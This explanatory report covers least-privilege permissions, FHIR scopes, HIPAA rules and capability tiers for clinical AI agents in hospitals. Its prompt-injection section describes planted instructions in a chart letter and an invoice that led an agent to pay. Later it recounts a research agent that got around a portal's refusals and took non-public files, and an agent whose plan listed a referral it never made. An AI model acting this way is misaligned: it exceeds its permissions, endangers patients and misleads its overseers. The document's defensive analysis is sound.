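# Graduated Trust and Least-Privilege Access for Clinical AI Agents

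## What clinical AI agents do and how hospitals grant access

A clinical AI agent is a language-model system that chooses and carries out steps in health-care software. It might look up a laboratory result, draft a note, book an appointment or prepare an order for a physician to sign. Most of this happens in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main patient-record system, which also handles orders, messages and schedules. Each step requires permission, and the hospital decides which permissions to grant. Least-privilege access limits the agent to the permissions its current task needs. The hospital widens or narrows those permissions as it gathers evidence about the agent's behaviour, an approach called graduated trust.

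Hospitals already use AI that needs far less access than an agent does. A risk-scoring tool calculates a number from vital signs and laboratory values, and a chatbot answers questions with text. In both cases a person decides what happens next. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, count a system as an agent if it does at least one of four things: it runs in a loop where earlier outputs affect later steps, it calls outside tools or databases, it keeps a memory of the task, or it divides the work among several modules. Asking a general-purpose model a single medical question doesn't qualify. The team reviewed 223 studies and found that most research still relies on benchmarks and controlled tests, with little of it in patient care. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, say that once a system coordinates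 a sequence of steps, it has more need of bounded permissions, an audit trail and a way to hand the case to a human.

### An agent that prepares discharges

A physician might ask an AI agent to prepare the discharge of a woman who came in with heart failure. The agent reads her recent laboratory results, drafts the discharge summary, books a follow-up visit at the cardiology clinic and prepares an order for the diuretic she will take at home. A wrong appointment can be fixed with a phone call, but a wrong dose can put her back in hospital. These tasks need different permissions, and none requires access to another patient's record.

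Researchers have tested agents with roughly this set of powers, though not on live patients. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from real specialist consultations and ran them on de-identified records in a test EHR. The agents had 14 tools, of which nine searched the record, four created something in it (medication orders, requests for tests and referrals, appointments, messages), and one wrote files. Tasks took an average of 27 tool calls (requests by the agent to outside software). GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models tested in spring 2026, finished 46% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% when it had to succeed on all three attempts. Newer models may well do better.

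One failed run shows why an agent's text and its actions need separate checks. Claude Opus 4.6 mistook a woman's secondary adrenal insufficiency for the primary form and recommended a drug that the secondary form does not require and that can cause high blood pressure and low potassium. The agent also included an urgent cardiology referral in its written plan but never created it in the EHR. A clinician who read only the plan could easily have assumed that the referral existed.

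### One tool call, from the model to the record and back

The language model has no connection of its own to the EHR. It takes in text and puts out text, and ordinary software around it does the rest. Suppose the discharge agent needs the patient's potassium level. In a framework like the one Liu and colleagues wrote, which runs to about 300 lines of code, the call goes like this:

1. The framework sends the model the physician's instruction, the history of the task so far and a description of every tool, including the arguments each tool accepts.
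2. The model emits a structured call. It names the laboratory-search tool and fills in two arguments, the patient's record number and the standard code for potassium.
3. A connector, the piece of software that links the agent to the EHR, turns the call into a web request. Reading uses a GET request and creating uses a POST request.
4. The EHR server returns the matching result as structured data, and the framework adds it to the history.
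5. The model processes the longer history and emits either another call or a final answer, which ends the loop.

A GET request doesn't change the record, but a POST request creates a new order or appointment on the server. The arguments also matter because they determine how much data comes back. In the adrenal case, a general search of the woman's laboratory results returned 50 entries, while a search by the code for sodium returned one.

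Nobody writes out an agent's sequence of calls in advance. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on security when agents delegate to one another, points out that the sequence emerges as the model works through its context, which includes retrieved documents and the output of earlier calls. A hospital can review an ordinary interface program line by line before switching it on. With an agent, it can review the tools and permissions in advance, but not the calls, because the model hasn't chosen them yet.

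### Whose permissions the agent uses

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) distinguished authentication, which verifies the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorization, which grants access to certain information. People still confuse the two. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent can pass the identity check and still lack authority for the call it is making. They add that a model's decision to call a tool is only a proposal, and that another component must decide whether the call may run.

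Hospitals usually authorize staff by role. A ward nurse, a pharmacist and a billing clerk each get a set of permissions with the job. Hospitals can fit an agent into this system in two ways.

One way to grant access is through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The hospital sets the account's permissions once, and they apply every time the program runs. This suits a program that does the same thing every night. Surapani and colleagues note that a conventional service account runs stable code against known resources, whereas an agent chooses its calls as it runs. Permissions fixed in advance would therefore have to cover everything the agent might need.

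The other route is delegation, in which a physician signs in and the agent acts with some or all of her permissions. This ties the agent's work to a person and limits it to what she could do herself. That limit can still be broad, since a hospital physician can often open a great many charts.

### Connectors and permission scopes

Three standards come up repeatedly in this area. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), from the standards body HL7, divides the patient record into typed pieces, such as an Observation for a laboratory result or vital sign and a MedicationRequest for a prescription. According to *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning over patient records, clinical AI in production commonly reaches electronic health record (EHR) data through FHIR or a vendor's own interface rather than raw database tables. SMART on FHIR adds authorization. The Model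 Context Protocol (MCP) is a general standard for connecting models to tools, and *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026), a study of what medical agents read, reports that clinical assistants increasingly use it to reach EHR tools. The standards can work together, with an MCP server connecting the model to a FHIR interface.

SMART on FHIR builds on OAuth, the web standard that lets a user give one program limited access to another without sharing a password. When a physician opens the agent from inside the EHR, the agent's software requests permissions, called scopes. The EHR issues an access token, a temporary digital pass, for the scopes it grants, along with the identifier of the patient whose chart is open. HL7's *SMART App Launch* sets out the notation. The scope `patient/Observation.rs` allows the software to read and search observations for one patient. The letters c, r, u, d and s stand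 for create, read, update, delete and search. The prefix `user/` covers data the signed-in user can access, and `system/` is for programs that run with no user present.

In this notation the discharge agent needs about four scopes, and each leaves something open.

| Job | Scope | What the scope still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read laboratory results | `patient/Observation.rs`, with a filter for laboratory results | Every laboratory result on file for her, however old |
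| File the draft summary | `patient/DocumentReference.c` | Any kind of clinical document |
| Book follow-up | `patient/Appointment.c` | An appointment with any clinic |
| Prepare the diuretic order | `patient/MedicationRequest.c` | An order for any drug at any dose |

HL7 likewise notes that an app that only adds blood-pressure readings needs a scope that also lets it add other observations. Filters help narrow this access, but HL7 is still seeking agreement on which ones servers should broadly support.

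Scopes can also be very wide. `user/*.cruds` lets an agent do everything the clinician can do, and `system/*.cruds` lets it do everything the hospital's policy for that program permits. Neither FHIR nor SMART defines those underlying permissions, so the limit depends on how each hospital sets up its system. The asterisk also covers future data, so if the server later adds genetic results, the agent can read them. HL7 advises developers against using wildcards for convenience, and its *US Core Implementation Guide* tells them to request only the resources they need. Yet the SMART specification describes broad access for apps as consistent with common practice, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls broad access typical of EHR connectors.

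### Least privilege, and why hospitals use roles

All of this falls short of the principle of least privilege, which also comes from Saltzer and Schroeder. Under it, every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since an accident or error can do no more than the privileges allow. They also wanted fewer programs to audit after a misuse. They offered their principles as warnings more than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

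Role-based permissions are a compromise with that principle. Surapani and colleagues call them simple to administer but too coarse for decisions about individual calls. Hospitals have a plausible reason to accept coarse permissions, because nobody can list in advance which charts a nurse will need on a night shift, and wrongly refusing access can delay care. US privacy law also allows coarse permissions.

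The relevant part of that law is the minimum necessary standard in HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The standard, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to limit protected health information (PHI), meaning identifiable patient information, to the minimum needed for the purpose. It also applies to business associates, the outside companies that handle PHI for a hospital, so it can cover a vendor that runs an agent. Under *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a hospital's policies must identify which classes of persons need access, to which categories of information and under what conditions. The hospital needn't review each use, and it may give a class of staff access to entire records if its policy states and justifies this.

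HIPAA's minimum necessary standard exempts disclosures to a health-care provider for treatment and a provider's requests for information for that purpose, but not uses of PHI within the hospital, even for treatment. HHS's FAQ answer *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery* confirms this and adds that a hospital may satisfy the standard with role-based policies, including policies that allow access to whole records.

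When the discharge agent sends the summary to the patient's family doctor, the disclosure is for treatment and so exempt from the standard, but the standard does apply when the agent reads her chart on the ward, because that is a use. The hospital might be able to comply by placing the agent in a class with access to the full record, though the guidance dates from 2002 and 2003, refers to persons, and has no category for software that chooses its own queries. Either way, a hospital can meet the legal standard and still give an agent much more access than least privilege allows.

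### Prompt injection

Role permissions rely heavily on the judgement of the people who hold them. A nurse may be able to open thousands of charts but have no intention of doing so. An agent with the same permissions is, unlike the nurse, vulnerable to prompt injection, in which it reads text that looks like an instruction and wrongly treats it as one. For example, a letter from an outside clinic, now in the heart-failure patient's chart, might include a line asking the reader to send her full medication list to an unfamiliar address. A nurse would find the request strange, but an agent might try to send the list.

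Surapani and colleagues treat this as a case of the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security where someone tricks a privileged program into using its authority on their behalf. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but drops the read-only limit. The payment service checks the credential, finds it valid, and makes the payment. Training makes models less prone to such mistakes, but Surapani and colleagues argue that it only changes the odds, and that a component outside the model has to make the final decision.

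### Five places to narrow an agent's privileges

Least privilege for an agent can't be a single setting. Surapani and colleagues divide it into five levels, which look like this for the discharge agent:

1. **Tool inventory.** This is the set of tools the model sees. The discharge agent has a laboratory search and no tool for editing the allergy list.
2. **Invocation.** Seeing a tool need not mean that every call to it runs. A call to the order tool fails until the physician has confirmed that the patient is going home.
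3. **Arguments.** The record number in each call must belong to the patient in question, and the drug must be one the physician has chosen.
4. **Data returned.** A request for potassium brings back the potassium result, without her home address or insurance details.
5. **Delegation.** If the agent hands the booking to a separate scheduling agent, that agent gets the clinic calendar and no access to the chart.

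Common software is much better at limiting which tools an agent can see than at checking the values it passes to them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks in which all three controlled tool visibility but none checked argument values by default. Without that check, an agent that has a broad credential and may search laboratory results can search them for the wrong patient. A `patient/` scope closes this gap at the server, and the main clinical tools in *CliniCARE-Bench* close it in the interface by working on one patient at a time.

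It is hard to notice from the outside when an agent reads more data than it needs. *Accessed, never disclosed* tested agents on synthetic records and concluded that an answer free of PHI does not show that the agent read only what it needed. The experimental tools responded to every request, so a real EHR's permissions might have blocked some of what the agents read.

Even tight limits on each call can miss risks that arise when an agent combines calls. The discharge agent has good reason to read the chart and to send messages, but by doing both it can leak the chart. Surapani and colleagues therefore want least privilege to cover whole workflows and what an agent can infer from several sources, though they concede that researchers have proposed directions for this but have not settled on a method.

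Narrowing access can also cause problems. Under SMART, a server may return a success code for a search while leaving out results that the underlying permissions don't cover. If a filter hides the patient's latest kidney function result this way, the discharge agent may prepare her diuretic order as though the test had never been done. Surapani and colleagues ask developers to report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users along with blocked attacks, and note that the field has not yet agreed on how to measure any of this.

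## Why all-or-nothing access leads to too much access or none

A hospital could avoid wrongful refusals by giving an agent everything its supervising physician can reach, and it could avoid leaks and wrong orders by keeping the agent out. The argument against all-or-nothing access is that a hospital without finer controls has to pick one of these. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Nobody knows at set-up exactly which records and tools an agent will need.
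2. Permissions that stay fixed after set-up have to cover the most demanding task the agent might get. For most of its tasks they will be too broad.
3. Spare permissions are more dangerous in an agent than in a member of staff.
4. A hospital that finds this danger too great, and has no way to grant less, will keep the agent out and lose its help.

There is good evidence, mostly from outside health care, that fixed permissions tend to grant more access than needed. The evidence that hospitals reject agents because they lack finer access controls is much weaker, since hospitals have other reasons to keep agents out of clinical work.

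### How an agent ends up with too much access

Excess permissions were common long before AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which users and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. The excess lasts because people and programs rarely use it, so nothing goes wrong and nobody checks. Hospitals may differ from cloud accounts and software projects, but they have the same incentive to leave a working account alone.

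Coarse scopes cause much of the excess access. In an example from the same paper, a GitHub user signs an agent in with an older type of access token that carries the general repository scope. The agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and it can use them in every repository the user can access, even if the user wanted help with only one. Similarly, a hospital that grants an agent `user/*.cruds` lets it read and change every patient chart the user can access.

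Developers also have a reason to grant too much access. Surapani and colleagues observe that agents are valuable because they can carry out tasks flexibly, which tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at startup. Developers notice a missing permission as soon as a task fails, but no failure alerts them to an unnecessary one. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a security study of agent workflows in health care, describes how opening whole data sources and tools to agents lets a workflow do more but also passes sensitive information to a model whose output may reach an attacker.

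Agents and their users add to the problem. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, agents often pick a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that users tend to grant too much access when software asks for permission. Current agent software gives them few finer choices. IronClaw, one of the systems that paper examines, has four permissions governing what its isolated tools may do.

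### What hospitals report about their agents

Most of the hospital figures come from companies that sell products meant to solve the problem they measure. Imprivata, which sells access management to hospitals, announced a product for managing AI agents' identities and permissions in March 2026 (Imprivata, 2026). Six months later it published a survey, conducted by the research firm Vanson Bourne, of 250 US health-care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 28% of organizations had agents in production, 44% were piloting them and 21% planned to deploy them within a year. In 72% of organizations, staff deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least occasionally, and 37% described an ad hoc or unapproved approach to provisioning, the step in which an agent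 gets its identity and permissions.

The 72% figure is easy to overstate. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* opens by applying it to agents alone and leaves out "at least occasionally". Brinsa (2026), in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, points out that the figure doesn't mean 72% of deployments lacked approval, and that the survey doesn't link any of them to an incident. Brinsa also notes that respondents could choose several answers about provisioning. Alongside the 37%, 71% said that their IT department provisions agents and 47% mentioned approved self-service, so one hospital can have both a proper process and a way around it. The report gives no response rate, fieldwork dates or questionnaire.

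Brinsa reports that in clinical workflows, 35% of the organizations run agents under a clinician's delegated identity, 46% mix delegated identities with service accounts, and 16% use service accounts alone. Roughly four in five therefore let at least some agents act as a clinician. Access for these agents starts from a role that the hospital designed for a person, although a delegated token can carry narrower scopes than the clinician's full permissions.

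Service accounts have a different weakness because programs often share them. If three agents use one account, the account needs the permissions of all three, and the hospital can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off the others. Ferrum Health's *The Agentic AI Blindspot*, a vendor's summary of guidance from US and allied cybersecurity agencies, lists shared service credentials among the causes of access that grows over time. It adds that agents often get broad permissions at set-up and rarely lose them.

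Semperis, which sells identity-security software, commissioned a Censuswide survey of 1,100 IT and security professionals in several industries. TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* reports the health-care answers but not the number of health-care respondents. Three-quarters of those respondents expected AI-driven attacks on the systems that manage their accounts and logins. Only 27% were confident of a full recovery if an agent exposed an administrator's credentials. About 66% said their organization registers, authenticates and authorizes AI identities.

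Both surveys collected opinions from people in charge of security. Measuring over-privilege in hospitals would require an audit comparing the permissions agents held with the ones they used, and neither survey included one. The opinions also conflict. In the Imprivata survey, 86% of leaders were confident that they could control what their agents do, but only 17% thought their existing identity systems would suffice without changes.

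### The Ontario note-taker

One case shows how access can outlast its purpose. In September 2024, an AI transcription tool recorded a meeting of physicians from an Ontario hospital, though the hospital had never approved the tool. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital, sets out the facts as the hospital reported them.

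A physician left a hospital in June 2023, but the organizer of its virtual hepatology rounds didn't remove him from the invitation. It stayed in his personal calendar because he had used his personal email address for it, against hospital policy. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, which can read calendars and join video meetings, on his own device. On September 23 the tool used the link in the invitation to join the rounds and recorded the physicians discussing seven patients. The hospital found out when the tool emailed participants a summary and gave them access to a transcript, which included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment.

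The email went to 65 people. 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't reply. The commissioner's office responded that the hospital should have contacted Otter.ai directly. It also recommended an audit to make sure that departing staff immediately lose all access, including to calendar invitations. It wanted every virtual meeting about patients to have a lobby from which the host admits each participant manually.

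Otter.ai was a note-taker with no permissions in the hospital's EHR, so the case is more relevant to expiry than to scopes or roles. The invitation had stayed in the physician's calendar for fifteen months after he left, and the breach came in the same month he installed software that could act on it. As Brinsa points out, nobody hacked or forged anything. The link and the account worked as intended, and no system checked whether there was still a reason for the access.

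### Why spare access matters more in an agent

Staff also have more access than they need, and some abuse it. In the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 298* (2025), three hospitals reported that a physician with legitimate access to their shared record system had improperly used it to find newborn boys, then contacted the parents to offer circumcisions through his private practice.

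Hospitals tolerate this risk because they have ways to reduce it. Mondaq's *IPC Imposes Second Monetary Penalty Under Ontario's Health Privacy Law* describes how a clerk at CHEO, a children's hospital in Ottawa, opened records without authorization. Ontario's privacy commissioner found that the hospital had acted reasonably because it had criminal background checks, confidentiality agreements, annual training, alerts on high-risk records and role-based controls. Alerts and role-based controls would also work on an agent, but the other measures depend on a person having a history to check and a job they could lose.

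An agent also works faster than a clinician. A clinician's access role suits someone who opens a chart, reads it and decides what to do, and the time this takes limits how much harm one person can do in an afternoon. An agent can chain actions across several applications before anyone reviews the first. And if a hospital runs the same agent with the same permissions on every ward, a flaw that leads it to open the wrong chart on one ward can cause the same error on all of them.

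Prompt injection can let an outsider use permissions that the agent would not have used otherwise. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports experts' concern that an attacker could take over an agent working under a physician's supervision and have it look up sensitive information across clinical systems. With broad access to records, billing and messaging, an agent could also change passwords or modify doctors' orders.

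An agent may try another route when a system refuses its request, even if no attacker is directing it. Brinsa recounts a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI research agent was studying public spending on medicines in Australia. After a government statistics portal repeatedly refused its requests, the agent got in another way and retrieved non-public files, though nobody had told it to break in. Officials said it did not appear to have taken personal data, but their forensic review was still under way. In a hospital, permissions beyond what its task requires would give such an agent an easier route, because it could use them without breaking in.

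The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the US government on cybersecurity, goes further. According to a May post by Imprivata (2026), the council considers an agent with EHR access and excessive permissions functionally equivalent to a compromised insider. That comparison is fairer after a successful prompt injection. As a general description it goes too far, because an attacker already controls a compromised account, whereas an over-privileged agent may do its job properly for years. The agent may even be safer than an employee with the same unneeded permissions in one respect, since it won't look up neighbours' charts out of curiosity.

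The figures in this example are invented to give a sense of scale. Suppose a hospital holds charts for 200,000 patients, each with 1,500 entries such as results, notes and orders, and a ward physician's role lets her open any of them. Her agent is preparing the discharge of the woman with heart failure, which requires 40 entries from one chart.

| Limit on the agent's access | Charts within reach | Entries within reach |
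|---|---|---|
| The physician's role | 200,000 | 300 million |
| Patients now on her ward | 30 | 45,000 |
| One patient's chart | 1 | 1,500 |
| What the discharge needs | 1 | 40 |

Under the role, the agent can reach 7.5 million times as many entries as it needs. At one chart every two seconds, it could open all 200,000 in under five days, while the physician, at two minutes a chart, would need more than three years of full-time work. A real EHR might slow the agent down or raise an alert long before it finished.

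Most of the reduction in the table comes from limiting the agent to a single patient, a fairly crude step. The last step removes only 1,460 entries, but these might include a psychiatric history that has no bearing on her diuretic. The table also leaves out actions, and an agent limited to one chart can still order the wrong drug for that patient.

### Hospitals that keep agents out of clinical work

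Some large health systems are holding back on clinical agents. In February 2026, Becker's Hospital Review asked executives where they use agents, and most of the uses they named were administrative. At Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, an agent had sorted more than 150,000 IT support tickets in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours. Other agents there cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. Northwestern Medicine uses agents for administration, documentation support and coding, where it can accept some errors, but its vice president of information services said that high-stakes clinical work was "still in the first inning". Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents, and its chief information and digital officer said that governance, security and monitoring had to come first.

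These executives were talking about patient safety and oversight in general. None of them told Becker's that their hospital would use clinical agents if it could grant narrower permissions, and the last step of the argument holds only if something like that is true.

In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025, including developers, physicians and researchers. Nearly all said that clinical AI systems needed continuous human oversight, and the team concluded that no fully autonomous systems existed in clinical settings. It identified trust as the main barrier. Clinicians remain liable for the outcome whether or not they used AI, and they want to see the reasoning behind a recommendation. One start-up founder said that clinicians want determinism, and that a system that is sometimes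 wrong faces a limit he had no idea how to remove. Others doubted the motives of the companies selling the tools, or worried that an agent would corrupt data or behave unexpectedly.

Narrower permissions would help with part of this by limiting how much data an agent can corrupt and how far unexpected behaviour can spread. The study itself recommends building constraints into a system's architecture instead of relying on policy alone. But narrower permissions don't make the model more accurate or relieve the surgeon of responsibility, so a hospital with perfect control over access would still have good reasons to keep an agent from prescribing.

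The study's sample was small and leaned towards academic medical centres, technology companies and people with technical backgrounds. It included few or no patients, hospital administrators or front-line clinicians with little exposure to AI. The interviews also predate this year's models.

Other surveys suggest that hospitals are much keener on agents. Deloitte found that 61% of the health-care executives it surveyed were already building agents or had secured a budget for them. Imprivata's respondents estimated that agents take part in 33% of clinical workflows, which seems inconsistent with what the executives told Becker's. Differing definitions may explain some of the gap. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found that their interviewees shared no definition of "agentic", and some wouldn't apply the word to most of the products marketed that way. Some leaders may therefore report having an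 agent in production when others would call the same product dictation software.

It's also unclear how much a cautious hospital loses by declining agents, since even the best model often failed in *PhysicianBench*. Declining them doesn't necessarily keep them out, either. The Ontario hospital had never approved Otter.ai, but the tool came in through a former physician's own device. The Imprivata survey suggests that unapproved tools are common, though it didn't test whether strict hospitals have more of them.

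### Options between full access and none

Hospitals already have options between full access and none. They can let an agent read but not write, have it prepare drafts for a clinician to approve, or confine it to one department. This is a strong objection to the argument as stated, because a hospital worried about unneeded permissions can grant fewer and still use the agent. HonorHealth, an Arizona health system, told Becker's that it uses agents for follow-up after discharge and testing before surgery, and is not yet extending them beyond those departments. But all three limits still leave an agent with more access than many of its tasks need.

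A read-only agent can't prescribe the wrong dose, but it can open far more of the record than the task requires, as the agents in *Accessed, never disclosed* did. It can also read a letter that contains injected instructions. Whether those instructions do any harm depends on the agent's other tools, such as email.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds that an agent can create risk through access it doesn't hold itself. It may influence other agents that have wider access, or it may have the authority to approve someone else's access to sensitive data that it can't access itself. The second risk is plausible in a hospital. In the Semperis survey, 29% of health-care respondents already used agents for security-related help-desk tickets, and another 60% planned to within a year. If such an agent can approve access requests, it could give an impostor access to thousands of charts, even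 if it can't read them itself.

Draft-only access instead requires a person to review the agent's work before it enters the record. The agent can still save time. One person interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators that cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five per patient, with the clinician still checking every change. But review depends on the reviewer's attention, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* warns of approval fatigue, in which people who face too many requests start to accept them without much thought. Some errors are also hard to spot in a draft, like the missing referral in *PhysicianBench*. Draft-only access also doesn't limit what the agent reads while it prepares the draft.

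Departmental limits reduce the number of patients a bad agent can affect, but clinical tasks often cross departments. A participant in the interview study gave the example of ordering a wheelchair, which involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms. A discharge may need the pharmacy, transport and a nursing facility. The hospital can limit the agent to one department, which prevents it from finishing such tasks, or give it access to every department, which is much more than it needs for simple tasks.

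Read-only, draft-only and departmental access fall between full access and none, but each is usually fixed at set-up, and a fixed setting is too broad for some tasks and too narrow for others. Role-based access for staff has the same fault. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to the impracticality of resetting a person's permissions for every task, and argues that software could do so for an agent because the agent's task arrives as text.

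*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task and adjusting them as the task changes. An agent that needs more access would have to get explicit authorization instead of relying on the permissions it received at deployment. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, told Bettelheim that hospitals should consider credentials that let an agent do one task for a set time. His company has a commercial interest in this advice, but a time limit would address the fault in the Ontario case.

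Neither proposal settles when an agent has earned broader access. HonorHealth's chief transformation officer said the health system was learning from its first two uses and that patients had accepted them surprisingly well. A hospital in that position still has to decide what results would justify giving the agent access to a third department, and what kind of error should end its access to the first two.

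## Capability tiers: what an agent may do at each level

Before a hospital like HonorHealth can judge whether an agent has earned a third department, it has to settle what the agent may do there. Capability tiers are a way of writing this down. Each tier is a named level that fixes which data the agent may read, which actions it may take and who reviews them. A hospital builds a scheme of tiers in four steps:

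1. List the actions. The entries need to be narrower than tools, because one tool for creating medication orders covers both a repeat of a diuretic that the patient already takes and a first prescription for a blood thinner.
2. Rate each action by the harm it could do.
3. Set the review for each rating. An action might run and leave a log entry, wait for a clinician's approval, or stay off limits.
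4. Give the agent a level for each kind of task. The same agent might book appointments by itself and still need a signature on every note.

An agent's level can rise or fall with its record, but an action's rating stays the same however well the agent performs, because a wrong dose is as dangerous on the agent's thousandth order as on its first. Published schemes differ in whether they rank actions or agents and in what they count as harm.

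### Three levels of authority

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) sets levels for what an AI assistant paired with a rule-based clinical program may do. At the first level, monitoring and alerting, the assistant compares the program's output with the patient's circumstances and flags anything that doesn't fit. At the second, it makes recommendations, such as which cases need attention first, and a person reviews all of them. At the third, limited direct participation, it acts by itself in a few defined uses under continued supervision.

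For the woman with heart failure, a first-level agent would point out that she has no follow-up appointment. A second-level agent would suggest a slot at the cardiology clinic for a clerk to confirm, and a third-level agent would book it.

An agent starts at the lowest level and moves up only on evidence that it is reliable. Zabolotnii and colleagues list 16 metrics for tracking reliability, including the share of outputs that reviewers change and the share of actions that stay within the agent's authority. They present the metrics as a framework that still needs empirical validation. Their proposal orders the levels but sets no thresholds for when an agent should move up, though hospitals already make similar decisions about clinicians.

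The levels also limit what an agent does much more than what it reads. A monitoring agent may need to read much of the chart to notice that something is missing, so an agent at the lowest level of action could still have very broad read access. Zabolotnii and colleagues recommend giving the model a short, current summary instead of the full archive, but mainly because old and irrelevant details distract it.

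### Harm and autonomy on separate scales

Xu and colleagues rate the potential harm of the work separately from the autonomy of the agent. Their harm scale runs from R0 (administrative and operational work) through R1 (information for patients) and R2 (clinical decision support) to R3 (direct intervention or time-critical action). Their autonomy scale starts at A0, where the agent only makes suggestions. At A1 it writes drafts that a person must approve. At A2 its actions pass through checks, and a person must authorize sensitive steps. At A3 it completes whole tasks without step-by-step approval.

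Each autonomy level requires minimum controls. An A2 agent needs narrow tool access, rule checks before each action and, where feasible, a way to roll the action back. An A3 agent also needs live supervision with a way to stop it immediately. The survey sorts existing systems into nine areas of use, and none of these areas has A3 as its typical autonomy level or R3 as its harm tier.

A hospital shouldn't use the grid as a permission table. The grid pairs A2 with R1 to R3, and A3 with R2 and R3. Read literally, it would let an agent work alone on time-critical treatment but not on a billing form. It also leaves out the pairing of A2 and R0, where Xu and colleagues place hospital automation such as scheduling. They may have meant the column to show how much harm each level of autonomy can cause, rather than which work suits that level.

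R0 is also flawed because it is defined by the type of work rather than the consequences of an error. Booking is administrative, but if the agent books the wrong clinic, the woman with heart failure may go weeks before anyone checks her potassium. The grid is also a recommendation drawn from the literature, and the survey doesn't test it. Xu and colleagues found only six pilot deployments and six prospective studies with real patients.

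### Sorting by clinical consequence

Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, avoid some of this by naming tasks. They sort kidney care into three groups:

- The agent may monitor laboratory values, spot missing tests, organize the patient's data and draft documents automatically.
- A clinician must confirm a proposed medication change, a recommended kidney consultation or a suggested extra test.
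- Clinicians keep the decision to start or stop drugs that suppress the immune system, to change dialysis in ways that affect circulation, or to escalate care for a critically ill patient. Here the agent only offers support.

The boundaries between groups can vary by setting, so intensive care might require more approvals than routine monitoring of chronic disease. In addition to these groups, Thongprayoon and colleagues want fixed rules that the model can't override. One forbids prescribing potassium when the patient's potassium level is above 5.5 milliequivalents per litre, and another forbids drugs that can damage the kidneys when kidney filtration falls below a set rate.

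Fixed rules suit the discharge agent well because they apply no matter how much the hospital trusts it. They still depend on the data, so they could fail if a filter hides the newest potassium result.

A nephrologist can dispute any line of this list more easily than a label like "clinical decision support". But someone has to write such a list for every specialty. Thongprayoon and colleagues present theirs as a conceptual roadmap based on a narrative review, not as a tested system.

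### A hospital catalogue and the EU AI Act

*From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026) implements its tiers in software. Its catalogue divides hospital agents into five roles, such as answering questions, coordinating workflows and supporting decisions, and uses rules to assign each task a tier. All three authors work for Instil-it, a company in Hyderabad.

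| Task | Tier |
|---|---|
| Triage, giving medication, or work in the emergency department or intensive care | High, or safety-critical if the AI-assisted task missed its time target |
| Imaging reports and bed assignment | Medium, or high if late |
| Coding, claims and clinical documentation | Medium |
| Everything else | Low |

The last row is the weakest part. Ordering a scan is one of the catalogue's tasks, but no rule covers it, so on an ordinary ward it defaults to low. So would any new task that nobody had anticipated. Saltzer and Schroeder advised the opposite, refusing access by default and granting it only where someone has decided to. The time targets cause a different problem, because a hospital can be certain that a task is late only after the deadline, when it may be too late to choose a stricter review.

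The catalogue also includes a severity score for patients, based on age, chronic conditions, emergency visits and vital signs. As printed, the score falls as the breathing rate rises. A patient breathing 30 times a minute scores 0.8 points lower than an otherwise identical patient breathing 20 times, although the same paper treats any rate above 20 as a sign of respiratory trouble. This may be a misprint, and it doesn't affect whether a clinician has to review the case, which depends on a separate high-risk label. The score only determines whether patients with that label are rated high or safety-critical, and whether the others are rated low or medium.

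Dhar and colleagues match their four tiers to four classes that they attribute to the EU AI Act: minimal risk, limited risk, high risk and prohibited. If the tiers and classes correspond in order, every safety-critical task is prohibited. Yet their own system supports safety-critical triage and has a clinician confirm the result, which can't make a banned use lawful. Elsewhere in the paper, they instead put both high and safety-critical decision support under the Act's high-risk duties.

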